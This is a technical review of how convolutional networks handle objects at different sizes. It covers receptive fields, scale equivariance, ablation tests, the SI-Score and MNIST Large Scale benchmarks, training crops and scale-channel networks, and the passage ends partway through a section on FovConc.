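# How convolutional networks recognise objects at different sizes: the proposed mechanisms and the evidence for them

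## What scale invariance means and why convolution does not supply it

A convolutional neural network is an image-processing program that learns small pattern detectors from examples and applies each one at every position in an image. The size of a dog in a photograph depends on how far it stood from the camera, so a network that classifies photographs has to recognise the same dog at many sizes. *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (Jansson and Lindeberg, 2021) explains that size is in some ways harder to handle than position, because an observer can centre an object by looking straight at it but cannot keep every object at a constant distance. In image classification, the size often changes by about a factor of two. For tasks such as object detection and visual tracking, *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) gives a factor of ten or more.

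Convolution handles changes in an object's position by design, but not changes in its size. Trained networks still recognise many objects over some range of sizes, and researchers have proposed several internal mechanisms that could explain this. Finding such a mechanism inside a network is easier than showing that correct recognition depends on it.

### Filters, receptive fields and residual blocks

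The detectors in a convolutional layer are filters, small grids of learned weights, often 3×3. The layer places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this across the image. After adding a constant (the bias), the layer usually applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting grid of numbers is a feature channel, and each number in it is the activity of one unit. A layer has many filters and therefore many feature channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of them as input.

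The *stride* is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. A stride of 2 skips every other position and halves the width of the output. Most networks also shrink the grid by *pooling*, which replaces each small group of neighbouring values, say 2×2, with their maximum or average.

The region of the input image that can affect a given unit is the unit's *receptive field*. A first-layer unit with a 3×3 filter depends on 3×3 pixels. A second-layer unit reads a 3×3 patch of such units, whose fields overlap, and so depends on 5×5 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width $r_0$ for a network of $L$ layers with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

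$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Three 3×3 layers with a stride of 1 give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If the first two layers have a stride of 2 instead, the width is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels. By this formula, the receptive field is 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 483 in ResNet-50. In the more recent networks surveyed, it usually covers the whole image.

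That width is only an upper limit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels near the centre of the field have far more influence than pixels near its edge, because many more paths connect them to the unit. Under their simplifying assumptions, influence follows a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. A unit with a 483-pixel receptive field may therefore respond mainly to a much smaller area.

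Many networks also have *residual connections*, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, used to build the ResNet family. A residual connection carries a block's input past the block's layers and adds it to their output:

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}(\text{input} + \text{block}(\text{input}))$$

In the simplest case, the block is a convolution, a ReLU and another convolution. The block's input is then added to its output element by element, matching channels by number. If the input and output differ in shape, a linear projection first makes them match. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a final ReLU after the addition. The running sum passed from block to block is often called the residual stream.

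The two terms of the sum have different receptive fields. Suppose earlier layers have reduced the resolution by a factor of 8. Two more 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 1 then widen the field by 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 pixels, while the input that bypasses them keeps its original field. One channel can therefore add a narrower and a wider view of the same spot in the image. In a 2024–2025 study of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, André Longon proposes that some channels use this to add responses to small and large versions of the same feature.

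### Shifting a spot and doubling it

Let $x$ be an image, $f$ a layer or a whole network, and $T$ some change to the image, such as a shift or an enlargement. Then $f$ is *equivariant* to $T$ if

$$f(Tx) = T'f(x)$$

where $T'$ is a fixed change to the output, the same for every image. It is *invariant* if

$$f(Tx) = f(x)$$

which is the special case where $T'$ does nothing. (Jansson and Lindeberg say "covariant" for equivariant, as the older literature on image scale does.) An equivariant representation still contains the position or size of the object, in a predictable form. An invariant one has discarded it.

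A 3×3 filter with 8 at its centre and −1 in the other eight cells detects a spot one pixel wide. If the image is a single pixel of brightness 1 on a black background, applying the filter and then a ReLU gives 8 at the spot and 0 everywhere else. Moving the spot three pixels to the right moves the 8 three pixels to the right. This property is called equivariance to shifts, and it holds because the layer computes the same weighted sum at every position. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, note that convolution and pooling have this property when they visit every position, except at the image's edges. Most real networks do not fully preserve it, since a one-pixel shift in the input corresponds to half a cell on an output grid with a stride of 2.

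If the image is doubled in size, the spot covers 2×2 pixels. Each bright pixel then has three bright neighbours, so the filter returns 8 − 3 = 5 at all four. If the layer were equivariant in the simple sense, with the output doubling in size along with the image, it would return four 8s. Defining $T'$ as "double the output's size and multiply its values by 5/8" would fit these four values but fail at the next doubling. A 4×4 spot gives 5 at its corners, 3 along its sides and 0 in the middle, whereas that rule predicts about 3 throughout. At this size, the filter detects edges and corners instead of spots. With a bias of −6, only responses above 6 pass the ReLU, so the layer detects the one-pixel spot but neither of the larger ones.

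Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Just a Matter of Scale*, illustrate the same failure with a small plus sign, which one filter finds after a shift and misses after a doubling. Sosnovik and colleagues give the general rule. For a one-dimensional signal $x$, a filter $w$ and an enlargement $T_s$ by a factor $s$,

$$(T_s x) * w = s\,T_s\big(x * (T_{1/s}w)\big)$$

Filtering an enlarged image gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as filtering the original with a shrunken filter and then enlarging the output. On the doubled spot, the 3×3 filter therefore acts like a different filter, half as wide, applied to the original spot.

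Depth alone does not fix this. A unit several layers up has a wider receptive field and could learn to detect the 4×4 spot, but it would use its own weights, which the architecture does not tie to those of the small-spot detector. Jansson and Lindeberg say that a standard network has a "preferred scale", which its filter sizes, depth and pooling fix in advance. Max pooling over neighbouring positions does not help either, because on the doubled spot it takes the maximum of four responses that are all 5, and so returns 5.

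A second filter of twice the size would work. Stretching the 3×3 filter to 6×6 and dividing the weights by four gives a filter with a 2×2 block of 2s at the centre and −0.25 in every other cell. We then run both filters over the image and record the strongest response of each.

| Width of the spot | 3×3 filter | 6×6 filter | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 pixels | 5 | 8 | 8 |
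| 3 pixels | 5 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 4 pixels | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the spot's width doubles from one pixel to two, the response of 8 moves from the small filter to the large one. This is scale equivariance, at least for this pair of sizes, and taking the maximum over the two filters turns it into scale invariance. Most designs for scale-invariant networks use some version of this step. Some stretch the filters and others resize the image. Jansson and Lindeberg prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the filter weights are normalised correctly. The usual weakness is that the filters cover a limited range of sizes. In the table, the 4×4 spot is outside that range, and the response falls to 5, below the threshold of 6.

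The idea of analysing an image at many sizes together is older than deep learning. *Scale-space* theory, which Sosnovik and colleagues trace to work by Iijima in 1959, represents an image as a stack of copies blurred with bell-shaped (Gaussian) filters of increasing width. Fine detail disappears first, so each level holds the structures above a certain size. Enlarging the image moves each structure to a coarser level in a predictable way, which makes the stack as a whole scale-equivariant. Scale-channel networks extend the idea to learned features by running copies of one network on several resized versions of an image.

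### What "invariance" often covers

Jansson and Lindeberg rightly complain that writers on computer vision have used "scale invariance" loosely. In the strict sense, a representation is scale invariant if the output of a unit, or of a whole network, stays the same when the object grows or shrinks. A unit that always outputs zero meets this definition but is useless, so a useful invariant unit must also respond differently to different objects, such as a dog and a car.

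A network can process several sizes without being scale invariant. Many object detectors attach classifiers at different depths or take in a pyramid of resized images. This helps with objects of varying size, but it does not force the network to treat a small dog and a large dog alike. Jansson and Lindeberg argue that one therefore cannot predict how such a detector will respond to an object at a size it did not see in training.

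A classifier is *scale-robust* if its accuracy holds up when the size of the object changes. It can achieve this without any scale-invariant units, by learning one set of filters for small dogs and another for large ones, so good accuracy on resized images is poor evidence about how a network works internally. When Sosnovik and colleagues tested networks on resized handwritten digits, a standard network misclassified 2.56% of them and their scale-equivariant network misclassified 2.08%. Training on extra resized copies reduced the standard network's error to 1.96%, below that of the equivariant network trained without them. The equivariant design still helped, since its error fell to 1.76% with the same copies.

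It is also doubtful that scale equivariance guarantees accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues measured how far the internal responses of four networks departed from exact scale equivariance. The networks with smaller departures tended to be more accurate, but there was no apparent correlation within any single network. Two other networks with scale equivariance built in often did worse than a simple ensemble, which runs one network on three resized copies of the image and averages the results. Altstidl and colleagues leave open whether equivariance is insufficient for accuracy or whether those two networks were less equivariant in practice than in theory.

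The meaning of a robustness test also depends on the sizes in the training data. If a network trained on dogs 100 and 200 pixels tall, recognising a 150-pixel dog requires only interpolation. Detectors tuned to the neighbouring sizes may both respond well enough, much as the 6×6 filter still gives 6.75 for the three-pixel spot. Recognising a 400-pixel dog requires *scale generalisation*, which is correct recognition at sizes the training data did not cover. Ordinary photo collections contain objects at many sizes, so a network trained on them can pass a resizing test without having to recognise objects at new sizes.

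Altstidl and colleagues built a benchmark that separates the two. It contains emojis, handwritten digits, traffic signs and aerial views, each at all 48 sizes from 17 to 64 pixels. When they trained nine kinds of network on every size, accuracy was generally high. When they trained on only a third of the sizes and tested on the others, most of the networks became less accurate the further a size was from the training range. Accuracy usually fell faster towards small objects than towards large ones. None of the nine, including the two they had designed for the purpose, maintained its performance over large differences in size.

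### What an ablation can show

Researchers test whether a network relies on some part by *ablation*, which means removing the part or overwriting its activity, then measuring what the network can no longer do. The crudest version sets a feature channel to zero. If the channel is rarely zero in normal use, the later layers then receive input unlike anything in their training, and accuracy may drop for that reason alone. *Mean ablation* instead sets the channel to its average activity over many images, which removes the channel's information about the particular image but keeps its overall level normal.

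Suppose someone ablates twenty channels that look scale-invariant, and accuracy on enlarged dogs falls. This shows that recognising those dogs depended on those channels in that network, but not what the channels contributed. They may combine small and large versions of a snout, as the hypothesis holds. Or they may carry fur texture, which the classifier needs for dogs of every size, and the enlarged dogs fail first because they were already the hardest to classify. Ablating an equal number of other channels from the same layer helps to distinguish these explanations, as does measuring the drop in accuracy at the original size. A result with no drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, since other channels may carry the same information and compensate.

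A sharper test removes only the component that, under the hypothesis, responds to the larger size. In the two-filter spot detector, deleting the 6×6 filter should leave the response to the one-pixel spot at 8 and lower the response to the two-pixel spot to 5, below threshold. If a channel in a real network tolerates changes in size because it adds a small and a large version of a feature, then removing only the large version should likewise weaken its response mainly at the larger size. Equal losses at both sizes would count against the proposed mechanism, even if they confirmed that the channel matters.

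## Objects pasted at controlled sizes: the SI-Score test

An ablation can reveal a loss of scale robustness only if there is a good way to measure it. Ideally, one would change only an object's size and count how often the network still names it correctly. Photographs that differ only in object size are rare, so a team at Google Research made them by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset, SI-Score (Synthetic Interventions on Scenes for Robustness Evaluation). *SI-SCORE* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) then used it to compare several kinds of network.

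The objects come from OpenImages, a photo collection that includes object outlines. The team kept only objects that match a class in ImageNet, the 1.28 million labelled photographs used to train most of these classifiers, and dropped any that were partly hidden or cut off. This left 614 objects in 62 classes. The 867 backgrounds are nature photographs with no prominent object. In the size subset, each object sits upright in the centre and covers between 1% and 100% of the image area, in steps of 1%.

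An object's width grows with the square root of its area, so its width varies tenfold across this range. In an image 224 pixels wide, the usual input for these networks, a square object is 22 pixels wide at 1% of the image's area, 71 at 10% and 142 at 40%.

The size subset contains 92,884 images. Two backgrounds per object and 100 sizes would give 122,800, but the team discarded every image in which less than 95% of the object fitted inside the frame. Most of the discarded images were probably at the largest sizes, where long, thin objects are the first to extend past the frame. The largest sizes therefore include fewer objects, and more compact ones, than the small sizes do, so part of any change in accuracy there may come from the change of objects.

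### Same architecture, different sizes

Yung and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, both trained on ImageNet. The versions differ in how they normalise the activity between layers, a step that keeps the values in a workable range. BatchNorm rescales each feature channel using its mean and spread over a batch of images during training, and fixed averages from the training data afterwards. GroupNorm calculates the mean and spread separately for each image, over groups of channels.

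In Yung and colleagues' accuracy curves, the GroupNorm network was more accurate than the BatchNorm network on small objects, but less accurate once the object covered at least 40% of the image, or about 63% of its width if the object is square. They point out that most objects in ordinary scenes cover less than 40%, which favours GroupNorm.

Neither paper explains the crossover, which Djolonga and colleagues say is outside their scope. It matters for any theory of scale robustness because the two networks have the same receptive fields and residual connections. If the layout of narrow and wide receptive fields alone determined which sizes a network handles well, the two curves should look alike. One guess is that BatchNorm's fixed averages suit large objects because the usual training procedure enlarges objects (discussed below), but neither paper tests this.

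The differences between convolutional networks and vision transformers were smaller. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them from the first layer on. Yung and colleagues paired networks of similar ImageNet accuracy, because more accurate networks tend to be more robust. The two networks trained on the larger collection ImageNet-21k were about equally robust to changes in size. In the pair trained on ImageNet alone, the convolutional network was slightly better on small objects.

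### The effect of more training images

Djolonga and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. They pre-trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101x3, a deeper network with layers three times as wide, on 1.28 million to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned both on ImageNet. They divided each network's accuracy at each object size by its best accuracy at any size. A network unaffected by object size would score 1 at every size, whatever its overall accuracy.

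With more pre-training images, this ratio became more even across sizes. The improvement was largest for objects covering 10–20% of the image, and the larger network benefited more. Djolonga and colleagues show the size results as heatmaps. Their headline figures don't measure robustness to object size, because they come from other benchmarks, such as new photographs, corrupted images and video frames. On those benchmarks, the large network's error rate was 20–30% lower after the longest training on the largest set than after the shortest training on the smallest. Replacing ResNet-50 with the large network reduced errors by 5–20%.

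So more training data can make a fixed architecture more robust to changes in object size, but the experiment does not show which property of the data helps. Ten times as many photographs will include dogs at more distances, but also more breeds, poses and backgrounds. The experiment also does not show whether the networks' features became scale-invariant.

### Pasting, zooming and sorting

Pasting doesn't change the background or the frame, so it isolates size better than the alternatives. However, it can produce unrealistic images, such as a sofa in a meadow, with a hard edge around the object and lighting that doesn't match the scene. The edge affects small objects more, because they have more border relative to their area. Shrinking a cut-out removes detail, and enlarging a small one blurs it. Yung and colleagues average over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background, and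 they compare networks with each other instead of relying on absolute accuracies. This helps only if the networks are about equally sensitive to the artefacts.

Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, avoid the mismatched backgrounds. They cut the object out of an ImageNet photograph, fill the hole with plausible background generated by software, resize the object by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 and paste it back into its own scene. Their fine-tuned Swin transformer classified 79.6% of the images correctly with the object at its original size, 74.7% at 0.7 times and 78.5% at 1.3 times. The larger drop from shrinking may be partly an artefact, because a shrunken object exposes a ring of generated background that an enlarged one covers.

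The second method is to zoom the whole photograph, as in André Longon's ablation of ResNet18. This keeps natural borders and lighting. But if the image is enlarged and then cropped back to 224 pixels, the background grows with the object and the surroundings are cut off at the edges. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) note in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that photographers usually frame the main object well, so a tighter crop may show only a detail of it or miss it altogether. A network may therefore fail on a zoomed dog because the tail and ears are missing, even if it has no trouble with large paws. Zooming beyond the photograph's own resolution also adds blur. Shrinking the photograph avoids the cropping but loses detail, and requires either padding the frame or giving the network a smaller input. Digits on a plain background, as in MNIST Large Scale, have no surroundings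 to lose, but they are very different from photographs.

The third method sorts existing, unaltered photographs by object size. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of its class and tick what differed. The annotators ticked "smaller" for 2,866 photographs and "larger" for 390.

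These images are natural, but they always differ in more than size. The annotators marked a different pose in 39,862 photographs and a different background in 35,467. The labels "larger" and "partial view" tended to occur together, since close-ups cut off parts of objects, and dogs were labelled "smaller" less often than other classes. The typical pictures used for comparison were the ones that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence, so "smaller" partly means smaller than the size at which a ResNet-50 is most confident.

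Photographs labelled "larger" and those labelled as partial views were both among the easier groups for 209 models, most of them convolutional. The two labels are correlated, so this result is weak evidence about size itself.

### Random cropping enlarges the training objects

Objects appear at different sizes in training than in the original photographs. Most ImageNet classifiers train with *random resized cropping*, which picks a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of each photograph's area and resizes it to 224×224 pixels. If the rectangle is half as wide as the photograph, everything in it comes out twice as large as it would if the whole photograph were resized. At test time, the software resizes the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and takes the central 224×224. The average training crop covers 54% of the photograph's area, whereas *Resolution Switchable Networks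 for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) calculates that the central test crop covers about 77%.

Touvron and colleagues work out what this does to the size of objects. For a square photograph, the same object has the sizes $r_{\text{test}}$ and $r_{\text{train}}$ in the two procedures, with

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the training crop as a fraction of the photograph's width. Since the area of the crop is between 8% and 100%, $\sigma$ is between 0.28 and 1. On average the ratio is about 0.80, so an object at test is typically four-fifths as large as it was in training.

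By the same formula, an object in training is between 0.875 and about 3.1 times its size at test. About one crop in eight makes it more than twice as large, and about a quarter make it smaller, by at most 13%. A network trained this way gets plenty of practice with enlarged objects, although often only with parts of them, and little with shrunken ones.

These networks should therefore tolerate enlargement better than shrinking. Touvron and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops and tested it on images of other widths. They scaled the photograph and the crop together, so the network always received the same part of the scene.

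| Width of test crop (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Doubling the image width lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while reducing it to 128 pixels lowers accuracy by 11.6 points. Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, where objects are 1.29 times their normal test size. The extra detail in larger images could explain this peak by itself, but the match in object size between training and testing does seem to matter. Touvron and colleagues got better results on 224-pixel test images by training on 160-pixel crops than by training on 224-pixel crops, and the test images are equally detailed in both cases.

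Another part of the loss on small images arises just before classification, when ResNet-50 averages its last grid of activity into a single value per channel. At 64 pixels, that grid shrinks from 7×7 to 2×2, and the share of zeros among the averages rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. The final classifier then receives values unlike those it was trained on, regardless of what the earlier layers have recognised. Large images shift the averages the opposite way, which also affects accuracy. When Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers for 320-pixel images, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 79.8%.

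A moderately enlarged photograph may therefore be no harder to classify than the original. Enlarging it by a factor of about 1.25 brings objects to their average training size, but if the crop stays at 224 pixels, the enlargement also removes some of the surroundings. These two effects can cancel, so a flat accuracy curve over that range would be poor evidence of scale invariance.

In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested the role of cropping directly by training ResNet-50 repeatedly with different limits on how small the training crops could be. As they allowed smaller crops, the networks became more robust to unusual poses and partial views but less robust to smaller objects, as expected from the size mismatch. In the same series of experiments, random colour changes during training made networks more robust to "larger" objects. Colour has no obvious connection to tolerance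 of size, so this result is another reason to distrust the "larger" label.

### Does the tolerance come from data or from architecture?

Random resized cropping changes both the size and the position of an object. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) separated these two changes by training ResNet18 on ImageNet with each alone and with both. They then measured accuracy on the ordinary validation photographs.

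| Random changes in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5 |
| Size only | 67.8 |
| Position only (crops of fixed size) | 67.9 |
| Position only (shifts of up to 30%) | 69.1 |
| Shifts of up to 30%, plus size | 69.3 |
| Random resized cropping | 70.1 |

Varying the size helps on its own but adds almost nothing once the images are also shifted by up to 30%. This is surprising because convolution should already handle changes in position. Too much enlargement lowers accuracy. When Bouchacourt and colleagues drew mostly very small crops, averaging about 16% of the image area, accuracy fell to 63.7%, almost the level without any random changes. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between training and test sizes. All these figures are for photographs at their usual sizes, so they show what helps ordinary accuracy but are weak evidence about scale robustness.

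For invariance, Bouchacourt and colleagues compared the output of a network's second-to-last layer before and after a transformation. They defined

$$\text{invariance} = \frac{b - d}{b}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the outputs for an image and its transformed version, and $b$ is the distance between the outputs for two randomly chosen images, one of them transformed. A value of 1 means that zooming in leaves the output unchanged. A value of 0 means that the zoomed dog is as far from the original dog as from a random picture.

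They conclude that the training data is the main source of invariance and that architecture is much less important. Their measurements support this for brightness, colour and position, but not for size. Training made invariance to zooming in less variable but did not change its average, and random resized cropping barely increased it. ResNet18 and a vision transformer gave similar results, so the architectures they compared do not explain invariance to size either.

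An untrained ResNet18 cannot recognise objects, but on this measure it was on average as invariant to zooming as a trained one. This is probably because a zoomed photograph keeps its colours and much of its texture, so even random filters produce similar outputs for the original and the zoomed version. The measure therefore picks up similarity that has nothing to do with recognising the object. The result does not contradict Djolonga and colleagues, who measured accuracy rather than the similarity of outputs.

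### Tests from 2025 and 2026

All the SI-Score results above are for models from 2021 or earlier, and there seem to be none for current convolutional networks. The closest recent substitute is a test that shrinks whole images. In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, Kirupakaran (2026) tested 20 ImageNet classifiers, from ResNet18 to the newer convolutional family ConvNeXt and two kinds of transformer. The study measured the smallest image scale at which each network kept a set fraction of its full-size accuracy, so a lower value means the network tolerates more shrinking.

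More accurate networks tolerated more shrinking, with a correlation of −0.89. The fitted line is

$$S_c = 1.639 - 1.282\,A$$

where $A$ is the accuracy at full size and $S_c$ the smallest tolerable scale. A network with 70% accuracy thus reaches its limit at 0.74 of the original size, and one with 84% accuracy at 0.56. Once accuracy was in the model, neither the number of parameters nor the architectural family improved the prediction significantly. With seven families and only 20 networks, though, the test could easily miss a real difference between families.

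Kirupakaran also measured how stable each network's internal features were as the image shrank, and found no correlation with tolerance (−0.003). This agrees with Altstidl and colleagues' doubts about whether scale equivariance guarantees accuracy. But the confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. A single measure of stability could also hide a few important channels.

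The preprint also does not give the fraction of accuracy that defines the limit, and it leaves unclear whether the networks received fewer pixels or a blurred image of the usual size. Kirupakaran misreads the deviations from the fitted line, treating a positive deviation as extra tolerance when it means that a network needs a larger image than its accuracy predicts. ResNet18 (+0.022) is therefore slightly less tolerant than expected, and ConvNeXt-Tiny (−0.027) is slightly more tolerant.

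Newer convolutional networks still do worse on small objects in detection, where a model must locate each object as well as name it. In *Memory as the Backbone* (2026), a detector built on ConvNeXt-T scores 26.5 out of 100 for small objects, 47.4 for medium and 56.8 for large on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. A small vision transformer shows the same pattern, with 23.9, 41.7 and 54.4. These scores reflect location as well as recognition, and small objects are also harder to locate precisely.

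Models that combine images and text also do worse on smaller objects. In *CIVET* (2025), which tests how well these models identify an object's properties and position, shrinking the objects to a quarter of their size lowered accuracy in most cases. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, to find every copy of a given object in an image. These models divide an image into a limited number of units called tokens, and they found more of the objects when each object spanned more tokens.

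The newer models need fewer tokens across each object. With the same number of tokens per image, Gemini 3.8 needed objects 0.76 tokens wide to reach 90% on both the share of objects found and the share of answers that were correct, while Gemini 4 needed 0.29. Shi and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.8 identical images at three token budgets. For targets 8 pixels wide, the share it found rose from 0.44 to 0.54 to 0.71 as the budget increased, so at least some of the failures on small objects came from representing the image too coarsely. Similarly, a network may miss a pasted object 22 pixels wide in SI-Score because too little detail survives, even if the network's features would tolerate the change in size.

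## Scale-channel networks tested on digits of unseen sizes

Handwritten digits allow a stricter test of scale generalisation than ordinary photographs, because researchers can train a network on digits of one size and test it on others. Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, ran this test on an ordinary convolutional network and on several networks that process resized copies of the image. Their longer journal article, *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, adds further experiments and a test on photographs. The ordinary network failed at most of the new sizes. Some of the networks that process resized copies succeeded almost completely, but one did no better than the ordinary network.

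### One network, seventeen copies of the image

A scale-channel network first makes resized copies of the input image. The main experiments use 17 copies, each about 1.19 times (2^¼) as wide as the one before, so the widest is 16 times as wide as the narrowest. The same convolutional network, with the same weights, then processes each copy. Each run is called a scale channel and outputs ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. For each digit, the scale-channel network takes the maximum or the average of the 17 scores. Its answer is the digit with the highest combined score.

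The copies differ in width, but the network inside each scale channel takes an input of fixed size, so Jansson and Lindeberg give each channel a window of that size from the centre of its copy. In a strongly enlarged copy, the window covers only the middle of the original image, in fine detail, while in a shrunken copy it covers the whole image coarsely. They call this "foveated", after the fovea, the small central part of the retina where vision is sharpest. A centred digit of any size within the range of the copies will fit the window well in at least one of them.

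### Why pooling gives invariance, and where it stops

Let $f$ be an image, $f_t$ the same image enlarged by a factor $t$, and $\phi_s$ the scale channel that resizes its input by $s$ before running the network. Enlarging an image by $t$ and then by $s$ is the same as enlarging it once by $st$, so

$$\phi_s(f_t) = \phi_{st}(f)$$

The enlarged image therefore produces the same scores as the original, but in different scale channels. This is scale equivariance. The maximum does not depend on which channel a score came from, which gives

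$$\max_s \phi_s(f_t) = \max_s \phi_{st}(f) = \max_s \phi_s(f)$$

The same argument works for the average. HMAX, an older model of the visual cortex, also takes a maximum over sizes.

The last step of the equation requires that multiplying every size in the set by $t$ gives back the same set. This holds for an infinite series of copies with no smallest or largest, but a real network can make only a finite number of copies. For example, a network might have five scale channels, which resize the image by factors from 1/4 to 4. The table shows invented scores for the digit 3 as a handwritten 3 doubles in size three times.

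| Size of the digit | ×1/4 | ×1/2 | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

Each time the size doubles, the scores move one column to the left. The average starts to fall at size 4, when one of the lower scores leaves the range. The maximum falls only at size 8, when the highest score leaves it.

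The zeros on the right are also an assumption, because they hold only if the network gives low scores to digits far too large for the window. If it instead gave a hugely magnified pen stroke a high score for 7, it could mislabel another digit as a 7. Jansson and Lindeberg argue that a network trained from scratch will probably learn to suppress such scores, since badly fitting views carry little useful information. They also recommend adding a few copies beyond each end of the range the task needs.

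The proof is also limited to a digit that grows around the centre of the image, whereas enlarging an image with an off-centre digit moves the digit outwards as well. With a finite spacing between copies, the scores match exactly only if the digit grows by a whole number of steps. For growth in between, the best-fitting copy is slightly too large or too small.

### Digits from 14 to 224 pixels

The MNIST dataset contains images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide. For MNIST Large Scale, Jansson and Lindeberg resized these images by factors from 1/2 to 8 and centred each one in a 112×112 frame. The resized image is 14 pixels wide at factor 1/2 and fills the frame at factor 4. Most digits have a margin around them, so they still fit at factors up to about 5.7. At factor 8 the full image would be 224 pixels wide, so the frame shows only its middle.

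The training set has 50,000 digits, all of the same size (1, 2 or 4). The test set has 10,000 other digits at each of 17 sizes. The results are averages over three training runs.

Jansson and Lindeberg compared four scale-channel designs:

- *FovMax* uses the foveated windows and takes the maximum score for each digit.
- *FovAvg* is the same network with an average in place of the maximum.
- *FovConc* also uses foveated windows, but puts the scores from all copies into one long list (it "concatenates" them). A final layer with learned weights turns this list into ten scores. An earlier network, SiCNN, combined its outputs in this way with the aim of recognising objects at different sizes.
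- *SWMax* slides the network across the whole of each copy instead of using only a central window, then takes the maximum over all positions and all copies. The object detector OverFeat has a similar structure.

The ordinary network had eight convolutional layers and about 90,000 weights. It needed this depth because its receptive fields would otherwise have been too small for the largest digits. The network inside the scale channels had four convolutional layers, and each scale-channel design had about 70,000 weights in total, though running a network on 17 copies of the image takes a lot of additional computing.

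### Accuracy after training on one size

The first column below shows results for networks trained on digits of a single size and tested on sizes 1 to 4, averaged over the three training sizes. The other columns show results for networks trained on digits of all sizes from 1 to 4.

| Network | One training size, tested on 1–4 (%) | Trained on 1–4, tested on 1–4 (%) | Trained on 1–4, tested on 1/2–1 (%) | Trained on 1–4, tested on 4–8 (%) |
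|---|---|---|---|---|
| FovAvg | 99.32 | 99.40 | 99.20 | 96.50 |
| FovMax | 99.32 | 99.32 | 99.16 | 94.37 |
| SWMax | 97.60 | 98.82 | 97.05 | 79.40 |
| Ordinary CNN | 61.67 | 99.09 | 88.23 | 73.98 |
| FovConc | 59.00 | 99.33 | 89.70 | 89.54 |

The averages in the first column include the training size and sizes close to it, so they overstate how well the weaker networks handle more distant sizes. After training on size 2, the ordinary network classified 99.4% of size-2 digits correctly. Its accuracy was 95.5% on digits 1.4 times smaller, 53.6% at size 1 and 14.4% at size 1/2 (guessing would give about 10%). FovMax, trained on the same digits, was 98.8% accurate at size 1/2.

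The choice of training size changed the accuracy of FovMax and FovAvg by less than 0.2 percentage points on sizes 1 to 4. Both did worse at size 8, where FovAvg was 88.5% accurate and FovMax 75.9% after training on size 2. Many digits of that size are partly outside the frame, so this drop is weak evidence about invariance. FovAvg did better than FovMax on sizes 4 to 8, even though the average changes first in the invented example. This is possible because a lower average doesn't change the network's answer if the correct digit still has the highest average.

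The copies don't need to be very close together. Jansson and Lindeberg trained FovMax on size 2 with five copies, each twice as wide as the one before. It was 99.2% accurate at sizes 1, 2 and 4, which match the spacing of the copies, but only about 97.5% accurate halfway between them. These dips disappeared when they reduced the factor between copies from 2 to 1.4, and reducing it to 1.19 brought almost no further gain. The theory predicts dips at these in-between sizes, which is good evidence that the network recognises new sizes by moving the digit's scores from one copy to another.

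In a second experiment, Jansson and Lindeberg varied the range of the copies by using three, five, seven or nine of them, keeping the steps at 1.4 and training on the same size 2 digits each time. The wider the range of the copies, the wider the range of digit sizes that FovMax and FovAvg recognised.

### Why FovConc fails

FovConc also processes the digit at several sizes with shared weights. It would behave exactly like FovAvg if its final layer learned to give every copy the same weight, but training on one size does not teach it to do this.

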